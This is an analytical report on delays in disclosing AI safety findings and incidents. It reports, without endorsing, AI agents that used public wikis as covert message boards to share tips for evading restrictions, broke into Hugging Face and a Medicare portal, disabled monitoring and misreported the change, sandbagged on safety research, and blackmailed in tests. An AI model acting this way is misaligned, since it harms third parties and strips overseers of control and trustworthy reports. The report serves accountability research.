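Courts have disagreed about whether outsiders may see what Meta's lawyers told its researchers. In January 2026, a federal judge in California held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain documents about Meta's research on young users, according to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026). In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's order, holding only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had filed a brief supporting Meta.

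Two other federal rulings are more useful to anyone trying to reconstruct a softened report. In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang let Meta withhold lawyers' messages urging changes to a slide deck but ordered it to produce the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). In August, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which privilege does not cover. She refused to bar Sattizahn's testimony altogether, though she doubted that his work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook.

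Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) describes an example the judge gave. If a lawyer tells a researcher to change report A, and the company publishes the revised version A1, the lawyer's message may stay secret, but the researcher can still testify about what was in A. A court can then compare the two versions without reading the legal advice. This only works if someone wrote A, so it would not recover the answers to questions that Meta had removed from a survey.

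Meta settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general five days after that ruling, for up to about $17 billion, and admitted no wrongdoing. The deal also resolves the District of Columbia's claims, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026), so the District's lawsuit will probably end without a decision on whether Meta used its lawyers to hide research. An independent auditor will get access to internal documents to check that Meta complies with the settlement. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, thinks the states will have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

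In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Meta has appealed. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) reported that a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for harm to children, in a case that led to combined penalties of $942 million. In late October Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the next Los Angeles trial, the second after jury selection had begun, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). About 9,800 cases against the largest social media companies were still pending in November, about 2,000 of them from school districts, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

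The rules that Sattizahn described may not apply to AI researchers, at Meta or elsewhere, but the delay in disclosure is relevant to AI. Outsiders needed lawsuits, several judges and between two and five years to see messages and studies that Meta had all along. Frontier developers replace their models much faster than that, so a safety finding that took as long to surface would describe a system long out of use.

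### Late system cards

A missing system card is easier to notice than a missing paper, because the model's release is public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still had not published one, according to Fortune (2025). The report came out by mid-April, and Kahn and Nolan, writing in Fortune, quoted an AI governance expert who called the report "meager" and "worrisome".

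Earlier that year, OpenAI had similarly released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card.

If Google had finished its tests before the launch, as it said, then only the write-up was late. But people were already using the model without any way to check what Google had tested or how well the model had done. A model card published weeks after launch also can't help them decide whether to start using the model.

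Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. This makes it harder to release a model well before its report, as Google did, at least for models the law covers. The law does much less to prevent reports with little detail, since developers still decide how much of each test to describe.

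### Unflattering results that labs published

Labs also publish findings that embarrass them. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for its Claude 4 models that one of them had resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. When the model was tested with users who were committing serious wrongdoing and was told to take initiative, it sometimes locked them out of their systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic could have foreseen the hostile headlines that followed.

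OpenAI warned the same year that training can teach a model to obscure its intentions in its chain of thought. This was awkward for OpenAI to publish, because the company relies on reading the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. The public account of attacks by METR's David Rein on Anthropic's internal monitoring also made that monitoring look bad.

Some alarming announcements are better evidence of candour than others. Anthropic also warned in 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, as Sherwood News reported. In reporting this safety finding, Anthropic was also telling customers that Mythos was extremely capable. The blackmail result is better evidence of candour because a model's willingness to blackmail people would attract hardly any customers.

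These examples show that labs publish some research that hurts them, but not how often review stops an unflattering paper. A lab may also find it easier to approve a paper about a weakness that it has already fixed, or that all its rivals share, than one about a current problem unique to its own product.

### Counting what nobody published

Outsiders can count the safety papers a lab publishes, but they don't know how many its researchers wrote or wanted to write. If a lab publishes 40 papers in a year, the public record would look the same whether it had withheld 10 others (20% of the total) or 60 (60%).

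Changes in the number of safety papers a lab publishes are weak evidence of how strict its review is. A fall from 40 papers to 25 could result from stricter review, but also from a smaller safety team or from its members moving to product work. Many results also stay unpublished because writing a paper takes weeks, the finding is minor, or somebody else published it first. A count of unpublished results would therefore overstate how much a lab was hiding. Counting only formal refusals would miss the papers that reviewers stalled until their authors gave up.

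Interviews don't show how often companies block papers. Researchers who have had a paper blocked have more reason to call a reporter than those whose papers were approved, which makes blocking look more common. But current employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs, so some cases may go unreported. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

A lab could make much of this countable by logging every paper submitted for review, with the dates, the decision, the reason, and the first and last drafts. An outside auditor could read the log in confidence and publish only the totals. Comparing drafts would also reveal papers that had changed from "our model conceals its errors" to something vaguer, which would otherwise just be counted as published. The log would still miss projects that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

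## Delays in reporting incidents

Reporting an incident is often more urgent than publishing a safety paper, which can spend a month in review without harming anyone outside the company. If an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser) has broken into someone's account or filled their website with messages, that person needs to know soon, and the company running the agent may be the only one able to explain what happened.

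### From event to public report

A company first has to detect an incident. Its staff then classify it, which determines who handles it and which rules apply, and investigate its extent. After that, they can notify the people affected and publish an account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar sequence, from "detection and triage" to "external reporting". The steps can overlap, and a company can warn a victim long before it understands the cause.

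Delays can occur at any of these steps. An event on an unmonitored system goes undetected. Classifying an event takes little time, but it can add months if the event goes to a research team, which is used to writing things up when it has enough material, rather than a security team, which is used to phoning the victim. An investigation has no natural end, because each search of the logs may turn up something else to search for.

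*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm as well as events that did. It identifies seven design choices for reporting systems, including how far a risk must have materialised before it has to be reported. If a company counts only actual harm, a lot of alarming behaviour will be known only to its researchers.

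A reporting delay can usefully be measured from the date of the event or from the date the company discovered it. Suppose one company discovers a break-in after 60 days and announces it the next day, while another discovers one after a day and announces it 60 days later. Both announcements come 61 days after the break-in, but the first company was slow to detect it and the second was slow to disclose it. Outsiders can sometimes establish the date of the event themselves, but they usually have to rely on the company for the date of discovery.

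### The German wiki

In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on web research tasks began to use DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. They left each other answers and tips for getting around their restrictions. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

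Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, working as the Nightingale Collective, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Willison (2026) summarised their timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, and SiliconANGLE added the visits from OpenAI's network. The timeline below combines these sources with the letters between OpenAI and Congress.

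| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test edits on a different wiki |
| 24 May | Agents first write to DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and begins deleting the posts |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network addresses first browse the site |
| 22 June | The editing stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents post a last burst of messages on another topic |
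| 10 August | Members of Congress ask OpenAI about other incidents |
| Late August | Von Arx and Slade Byrd find the posts |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies to Congress, mentioning earlier events in a footnote |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the episode |

Published counts of the posts differ, mostly because writers counted different sites. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) and *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) both give more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki and 18,000 across all the sites the researchers had found by then. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts all 18,000 on DseWiki, which looks like a mistake. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026)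 refers to nearly 20,000 messages on several websites, apparently rounding up from 18,000.

The best interpretation is therefore that about 17,000 posts were on DseWiki and 1,000 were elsewhere. Anyone can check these counts in the researchers' released data, which Willison turned into a searchable database.

It is harder to establish when OpenAI knew. The visitors on 21 June browsed the site the way a person would, and the agents stopped the next day, so the researchers inferred that employees had probably found the activity and shut it down. That seems likely, but a training run could also have ended on schedule, and employees could have known long before executives did. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials learned of the episode "weeks" before publication and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach, a more serious attack by OpenAI's agents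 in July. "Weeks" could mean June or August. Nolan points out that OpenAI's statement left out what the company had known and when.

Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity. Reuters reported that their efforts "met resistance from others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers". An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false."

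Willison calls this denial specific and quite narrow, and he is right. The spokesperson denied that lawyers had discouraged an inquiry into this one incident, while the sources described resistance to a wider inquiry, from lawyers among others. Both statements could be true if, for example, a lawyer accepted an investigation of the wiki but objected to a search for similar cases. According to Nolan's summary of the Reuters article, which goes further than the passages Willison quotes, employees said that executives pressured them to keep quiet. Outsiders cannot judge between the anonymous accounts and the carefully worded denial without seeing the internal messages.

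Willison also found it hard to see why OpenAI would cover up something when the evidence was on public websites. But it had been there for more than two months, and the moderator who deleted the posts had treated them as spam. Von Arx and Slade Byrd had no tip and found the posts only because they went looking for stray AI agents on the open web.

### Research or security

In its first response, OpenAI disputed the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the researchers' report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. In a fuller explanation the next day, the company wrote, "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," and added that it communicated such findings in publications like system cards.

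On this account, OpenAI handled incidents through two channels. The Hugging Face breach damaged the security of two companies, so it went through a conventional incident response and became public within days. The wiki posts went to researchers because they looked to OpenAI like another example of behaviour it had already described in research on its internal coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6, a model series it released in 2026. OpenAI said that keeping the two channels separate had become harder in 2026, as misalignment began to affect the outside world in new ways.

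This is a believable description of how a company sorts its problems. The agents stole nothing from DseWiki, and a public wiki is meant for strangers to edit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI had signed a European code with reporting deadlines, but also that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

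A system card can't replace an incident report. Readers might learn from a card that a model sometimes communicates with other copies of itself through channels it should not use. A researcher can use that to design a test, but the owner of a wiki learns nothing from it about the 17,000 messages on his site. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI accepted this distinction, writing that it was past time to set standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". Stan makes a similar criticism, that OpenAI published categories of risk but withheld the instances.

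The explanation is also more plausible for June than for August. In June, a researcher might reasonably have thought that agents swapping answers on a wiki was just an odd way to cheat on a test. By late July, OpenAI knew that another group of agents had swapped messages and then broken into a company. Anyone who knew about both incidents had a good reason to review the wiki incident and reclassify it.

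A research label also doesn't explain why nobody wrote to the people who ran the sites. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki. Days after the story broke, he said in an article carried by Euronext that OpenAI had not contacted him. OpenAI did not directly answer when asked whether it was contacting site owners. By then, Von Arx's group had found credible signs of agents on 23 more sites, and she warned that every estimate was incomplete. Fortune (2026) also described outsiders steadily adding to the list. The owners of those sites were relying on volunteers for information that OpenAI could have looked for in its own logs.

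OpenAI reported the wiki episode to one authority, the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report but would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had judged the episode serious enough to tell a regulator while saying nothing to the public. If it arrived later, it would show much less.

### What Congress asked

Members of Congress had been asking about incidents like this one for weeks. On 31 July, Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, who lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to request a briefing on the Hugging Face breach (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 28 colleagues sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter with 23 questions covering the breach, whether anyone had warned of it, and who outside the company had heard about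 it (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

Two of the questions could have led OpenAI to disclose the wiki. One asked whether OpenAI's agents had affected other companies "in similar ways", such as by breaching internal systems or copying proprietary information. OpenAI could have answered no without mentioning DseWiki, since the agents hadn't broken into it. The other asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model or agent had acted outside its authorised boundary, whether in training, evaluation or everyday work. It also asked how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to a government body, an affected third party or the public. OpenAI would have found it hard to answer that question fully without counting the wiki.

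OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the letter's deadline. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. In it, OpenAI referred him to a conference talk, a blog post and investigators' reports that were already public, and gave no count. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe them. The researchers published four days after the reply.

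The footnote's dates match the wiki activity, but they also match agents' use of a message board inside OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI had described that board publicly on 26 August. The footnote therefore can't show that OpenAI was alluding to the wiki. Either way, it shows that OpenAI knew of earlier events when Congress asked for a number, and didn't give one.

Casar asked again, with a deadline of 15 September. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for a list of every website the agents had used and an explanation of how OpenAI had failed to notice thousands of posts over several weeks. He set a deadline of 24 September, and Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions due on 1 October, according to TechSpot. Deadlines like these are requests, but a company that misses one risks bad publicity and perhaps a later subpoena, which it would have to obey.

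### Hugging Face, Medicare and earlier cases

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the intrusion covers 9 to 13 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an internal alert. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

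Two days from detection to publication is fast, but Hugging Face had already found and stopped the attack by the time OpenAI got in touch. Most of the delay was in detecting the attack. OpenAI says it was not running its chain-of-thought monitoring system on these tests, and that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate of its own system in hindsight. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

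An earlier delay inside OpenAI may have mattered more. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. Within days, the agents had built another one and were using it to plan the attack.

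OpenAI has since dated one of its findings about agents passing messages through that service to 25 May. If this was what the internal team saw, the people who needed the finding on 5 July still didn't have it after 41 days. This could have happened without anyone deciding to hide it. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the breach.

The first announcement came quickly, 12 days after the attack began, but it was incomplete. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had compromised accounts on other companies' platforms. A month later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, reported that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the message board and about 700 in the attack. The investigation covered this attack, not the wiki.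 On 16 September, 69 days after the attack began, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had already targeted two Hugging Face accounts in mid-May, according to Financial Express.

The Australian government waited longer to be told. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after the discovery. As with Hugging Face, most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the access, but OpenAI also took longer to report it once it knew. By August OpenAI already knew that its agents could break into other people's systems, so even a ten-day wait is harder to excuse than it would have been in June.

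Anthropic's record is similar on the only measure available, the time from breach to disclosure. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest breach three to four months after it happened.

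OpenAI had previously kept quiet about an intrusion by a human hacker, who got into an internal forum where employees discussed their work in early 2023. Executives told staff and the board that April, but decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. As with the wiki, OpenAI based its decision on the type of incident. The New York Times first reported the intrusion in July 2024.

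### OpenAI's disclosure process

OpenAI published its reporting process in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, 11 days after promising one. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. The case then goes on one of three tracks, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

OpenAI sorts cases into three disclosure tracks. Cases that are "ready for disclosure" should become public within six business days, and those that need a "minor investigation" within 12. The "larger investigation" track will generally be for complex cases involving third parties and has no fixed limit. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it says security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks a case should be public and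 is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

The process improves on OpenAI's old practice of waiting until it had several instances to describe together. OpenAI now intends to report each one promptly, even when it has not fully fixed the behaviour. Each report should also cover how OpenAI found the problem, whether anyone was harmed, how far the investigation went and what remains unknown. Kai Chen, who leads research on the alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared disclosure standards.

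The third track is the weak point because it sets no deadline for cases that affect outsiders, which are the cases where somebody else most needs to know. The wiki, Hugging Face and Medicare portal cases would probably all have gone on this track. An unpatched flaw or a victim's privacy may justify holding back the public report, but not the warning to the victim. A fixed deadline for private notice, separate from the one for publication, would deal with this.

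Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on DseWiki on 21 June. A firm limit of twelve business days from that date would have required a report by 7 or 8 July, just before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident had not grasped that the agents were leaving each other messages. Security staff read news about their own company, so a public report might have alerted them, though it might not have prevented the attack.

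OpenAI published its first six reports along with the process. All six were late by its new standard, which is to be expected because the cases predated it.

| What the models did | Discovered in 2026 | Days until 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Put public copies of task files online to share them | 16 April | 153 |
| Used an exposed access key without permission, then invented data | 25 May | 114 |
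| Uploaded a file so that they could cite it | 25 May | 114 |
| Passed messages through an internal software service | 25 May | 114 |
| Told later stages of the same task to hide mistakes | 9 July | 69 |
| Inserted unrelated instructions into task summaries | 9 August | 38 |

Even the quickest of these took 27 business days, more than twice the limit for a case that needs a minor investigation. The three from 25 May took about 80. One of the three was no longer news, because OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face breach had already described agents passing messages through the same service.

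Fried and Sabin report that models uploaded files to public sites in October and January to get citations or search results. OpenAI took at least 206 days to discover the October upload and another 114 to disclose it. A reporting deadline that starts when someone flags a case would have shortened only the second delay.

### Whether the limits have held

OpenAI has since published more reports, one of which has usable dates. On 20 October it described two internal coding agents that had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. One switched off alerts, and the other removed monitoring from some code and then gave a false account of the change. The incidents happened on 3 and 6 October, and OpenAI detected each the day it happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026).

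The delays were 17 and 14 days, or about 12 and 10 business days. If the clock runs from detection, OpenAI just met the limit of 12 business days in the first case and would have missed the six-day limit in both. The coverage doesn't mention which track OpenAI chose. A company can hardly miss a deadline if it picks the track after it knows how long the work took. Publishing the track and its start date in each report would fix that.

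These were also easy cases for a process of this kind. OpenAI listed no affected outside parties (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*), so it had nobody to notify before publishing. It published before it had what it called a satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour, as the September document had promised. It also said it knew of several earlier deployments that had started with monitoring switched off. Casar had complained in September that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied reports of disconnected monitoring in earlier tests. The October report may be a partial answer, if it refers to the same events.

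It is harder to judge whether another report was late. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was covertly doing worse work when it took a task to be safety research. The first complaints came in late August, according to Inc. Russia. The finding was not among the six that OpenAI published on 16 September, when 12 business days from those complaints had passed or nearly passed. But the process did not exist in August, and researchers had to build a new evaluation to check the complaints. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment, according to the passage quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers came to suspect a problem gradually, with no alert to mark the date of discovery. A company could honestly date such a discovery to the first complaint or to the finished test weeks later.

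There are few dated reports to judge from, but OpenAI seems to have become considerably faster at disclosing events on its own machines. The comparison below measures each delay both from the first known event and from the company's discovery.

| Incident | First event | Discovery | Disclosure | Days from event | Days from discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024, by the press | Over 430 | Over 430 |
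| OpenAI, uploads to public sites | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | 320–350 | 114 |
| OpenAI, German wiki | 24 May 2026 | Probably 21 June | 5 September, after outsiders published | 104 | 76 |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September, to the government | 84 | 10–40 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 July 2026 | 19 July | 21 July | 12 | 2 |
| OpenAI, weakened monitoring | 3 and 6 October 2026 | Same days | 20 October | 17 and 14 | 17 and 14 |
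| Anthropic, breaches during tests | April 2026 | No public date | 30 July | 91–120 | Unknown |

The Hugging Face case looks best in the last column, but OpenAI had little choice about disclosing it, because Hugging Face had already said publicly that it suspected an AI agent and was investigating. The wiki's owner had made no announcement, and OpenAI's disclosure took 76 days and came only after somebody else's. This pattern is consistent with OpenAI acting fastest when others are about to find out, but two cases can't establish that. The breach was also far more serious than the wiki posts, which would be a good reason to treat it differently.

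### Notices to more than 100 organisations

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began a wider search of its agents' past activity. In early September it said it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four of them were Australian government bodies.

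The search covers roughly 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI expects it to take months, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI says that models sometimes used internet access in unintended ways, and that in other cases it had not, in retrospect, restricted them properly. It has found nothing as severe as the Hugging Face breach.

Most of what followed from the notices is not public. The total doesn't show how many recipients had suffered a break-in and how many had only received junk posts, or how long each had waited for a warning. To measure the delays, outsiders would need to know when the activity behind each notice took place, when it was discovered and when the warning was sent. The Medicare case is the only one where even rough dates for all three are known. OpenAI could publish those dates without naming anyone.

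A delay in reporting can leave recipients without the records of their own that they need to check what they are told. An organisation that hears in September about something an agent did in May may already have deleted its server logs. DseWiki's software happened to keep the edit history, so the researchers could still read in late August what a moderator had deleted in June.

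## What executives tell the board

Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, a director can inspect the company's books and records for purposes related to her role. If a model hid its mistakes in 30 test runs, for example, she could ask for the transcripts. But she would first have to know about the runs, and she would probably hear about them from the executives she is supposed to supervise.

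Most directors serve part-time and meet several times a year. Executives largely draft the agenda, and they write the briefing papers and choose the speakers. A director is free to phone a researcher, but a researcher who answers frankly bypasses the people who decide his pay.

### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) shows how making a board stricter can lead evasive executives to tell it even less. In the paper's model, directors both advise the chief executive and supervise him, which can mean overruling him. The information he shares helps them give better advice, but it also helps them decide when to overrule him.

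Suppose the company has to choose a project. The chief executive knows what kind of decision it faces, and the directors can work out which project is best only if they know that too. He wants their advice because it improves his choice, but he doesn't want them to make the decision for him, partly because he prefers a slightly different project and partly because he values being in charge.

The working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005), sets out the algebra. In slightly simplified notation:

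- I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1. A more independent board finds it easier to overrule him.
- g is the gap between the project he wants and the one that is best for shareholders.
- b is the value he places on keeping control.
- V is his uncertainty about the best project without useful advice, and v is what remains after good advice.

If directors who know the facts leave the decision to him, shareholders lose v + g², because he is still somewhat uncertain and also leans towards his own preference. Directors who take over can avoid that whole loss. Directors who don't know the facts would have to guess, so by taking over they remove only his bias, g². They weigh these benefits against the cost of overruling him, and the chance that they take over works out as:

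I × (v + g²) if he has told them

I × g² if he has not

Telling them therefore raises the chance that he loses control by I × v. He tells them only if:

(V − v) + I × v² ≥ I × v × b

The left side is his gains. V − v is the benefit of better advice, and I × v² is a small bonus, because directors who overrule him will choose better if they know the facts. The right side is the control he expects to lose. The benefit of advice doesn't depend on how strict the board is, but the expected loss grows in proportion to I.

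For example, if g = 0.1 and b = 3 in the model, V is 1/12, or about 0.083, and v is about 0.031.

| Board independence (I) | Chance it takes over if not told | Chance it takes over if told | His gain from telling | His loss from telling | Does he tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.0529 | 0.0370 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.0533 | 0.0740 | No |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 4.1% | 0.0535 | 0.0925 | No |

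He stops telling the board once I exceeds about 0.57. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison between gain and loss matters. This chief executive cares a great deal about control. If b were below about 1.7, he would tell even the strictest board.

Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board that hears more. But this reasoning applies poorly to safety findings. A chief executive gains from telling his directors only if they can give him useful advice. Directors who know little about AI can offer almost none, so he has little reason to tell them, however friendly they are. He might have more reason to tell directors who could help with the problem.

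It is also hard for a board to penalise a chief executive for withholding information because, as Adams and Ferreira point out, directors with limited time may not know what information they need. Adams and Ferreira concede that it would be difficult to test how much managers share with their boards, so their account remains a theory about incentives.

A later paper, *Biased Boards*, finds that much depends on whether a board can commit in advance to how it will use what it hears. For example, if a safety committee promised that a reported incident would lead to a two-week review and not an automatic cancellation of the launch, executives would have less to fear from reporting. An aggressive board also has strong incentives to gather information for itself, according to a summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024). If it has staff or evaluators who can do that, staying silent protects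 the chief executive much less.

### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's board had unusual formal power. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. Several former directors say he kept them too poorly informed to do their job.

The best-supported complaint is that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch on Twitter. Helen Toner, a director from 2021 to 2023, said so in a 2024 interview (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also accused Sam Altman of withholding information for years and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board". In 2026 she repeated the claim about ChatGPT under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on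 social media, former director testifies*).

Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but Toner had given the same account two years earlier.

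Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, answered Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That reasonably explains why executives might have thought the launch too minor to mention, but the arrangement was weak because they alone decided what was important enough to tell the board.

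Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. A March 2024 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission moved control of the fund away from him, which supports the claim about ownership. OpenAI said the arrangement had always been temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. Toner's claim that he hadn't told the board remains an allegation, because the filing can't confirm it.

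### The disputed safety reviews

The remaining claims concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told directors in winter 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

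Around the same time, Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the committee had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified about this in 2026. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but the company needed to set strong precedents as the technology grew more powerful. In Hagey's account, nobody mentioned the skipped review during a six-hour board meeting, and directors heard about it only afterward, when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor.

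A third episode is harder to reconstruct. According to a trial report carried by SarkariForms, former director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly said OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for an internal safety review of GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India. This account probably conflates two events. The Indian test took place before GPT-4's public release in March 2023, while OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo that November. According to Hagey's book, Altman made the remark about the lawyers to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who checked with the company's top lawyer, and he denied saying it. If that is right, McCauley was describing a conversation she knew about second-hand.

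| Claim | Kind of evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | Testimony from Toner; Zilis also testified that the board had no notice | Whether executives thought the launch minor or kept it from directors deliberately |
| Altman owned the startup fund and didn't tell the board | Document for the ownership, allegation for the silence | What directors knew about the fund's structure |
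| Altman said a safety committee had approved three GPT-4 enhancements when it had approved one | Allegation, in a journalist's account based on insiders | Whether he knew the statement was wrong |
| Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before its safety review | Testimony from Campbell | When OpenAI's executives learned of it |
| Altman misreported legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo | Testimony from McCauley, probably second-hand | What the lawyers told him |

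These cases concern a product launch, a possible conflict of interest and skipped or misreported procedures. None involves executives hiding a known catastrophe. But a director who can't trust executives when they say a review took place would have no better reason to trust them when they say it found nothing.

### The firing and the review that followed

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* recounts that the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and giving no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Toner and McCauley left the board. The directors had relied on a few executives to find out what was happening, and when they acted, they couldn't persuade the rest of the company that they were right.

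Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had supplied much of their evidence. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors at their request, and that most of its screenshots came from Murati. He had kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussion disappear.

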